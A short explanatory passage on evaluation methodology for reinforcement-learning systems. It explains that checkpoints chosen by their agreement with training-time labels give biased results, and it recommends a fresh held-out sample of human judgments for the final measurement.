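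*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises evaluating the final system with held-out human judgments. Labels from checks during training don't count as held-out if the developer used them to decide when to stop. A developer who compares 12 saved versions and keeps the one with the fewest disagreements has chosen it partly for its luck on those labels. Asghari and colleagues avoided this problem by using 1,000 questions to choose settings and another 1,000 to measure the result. An operator can do the same by drawing a new random sample after choosing the final version.
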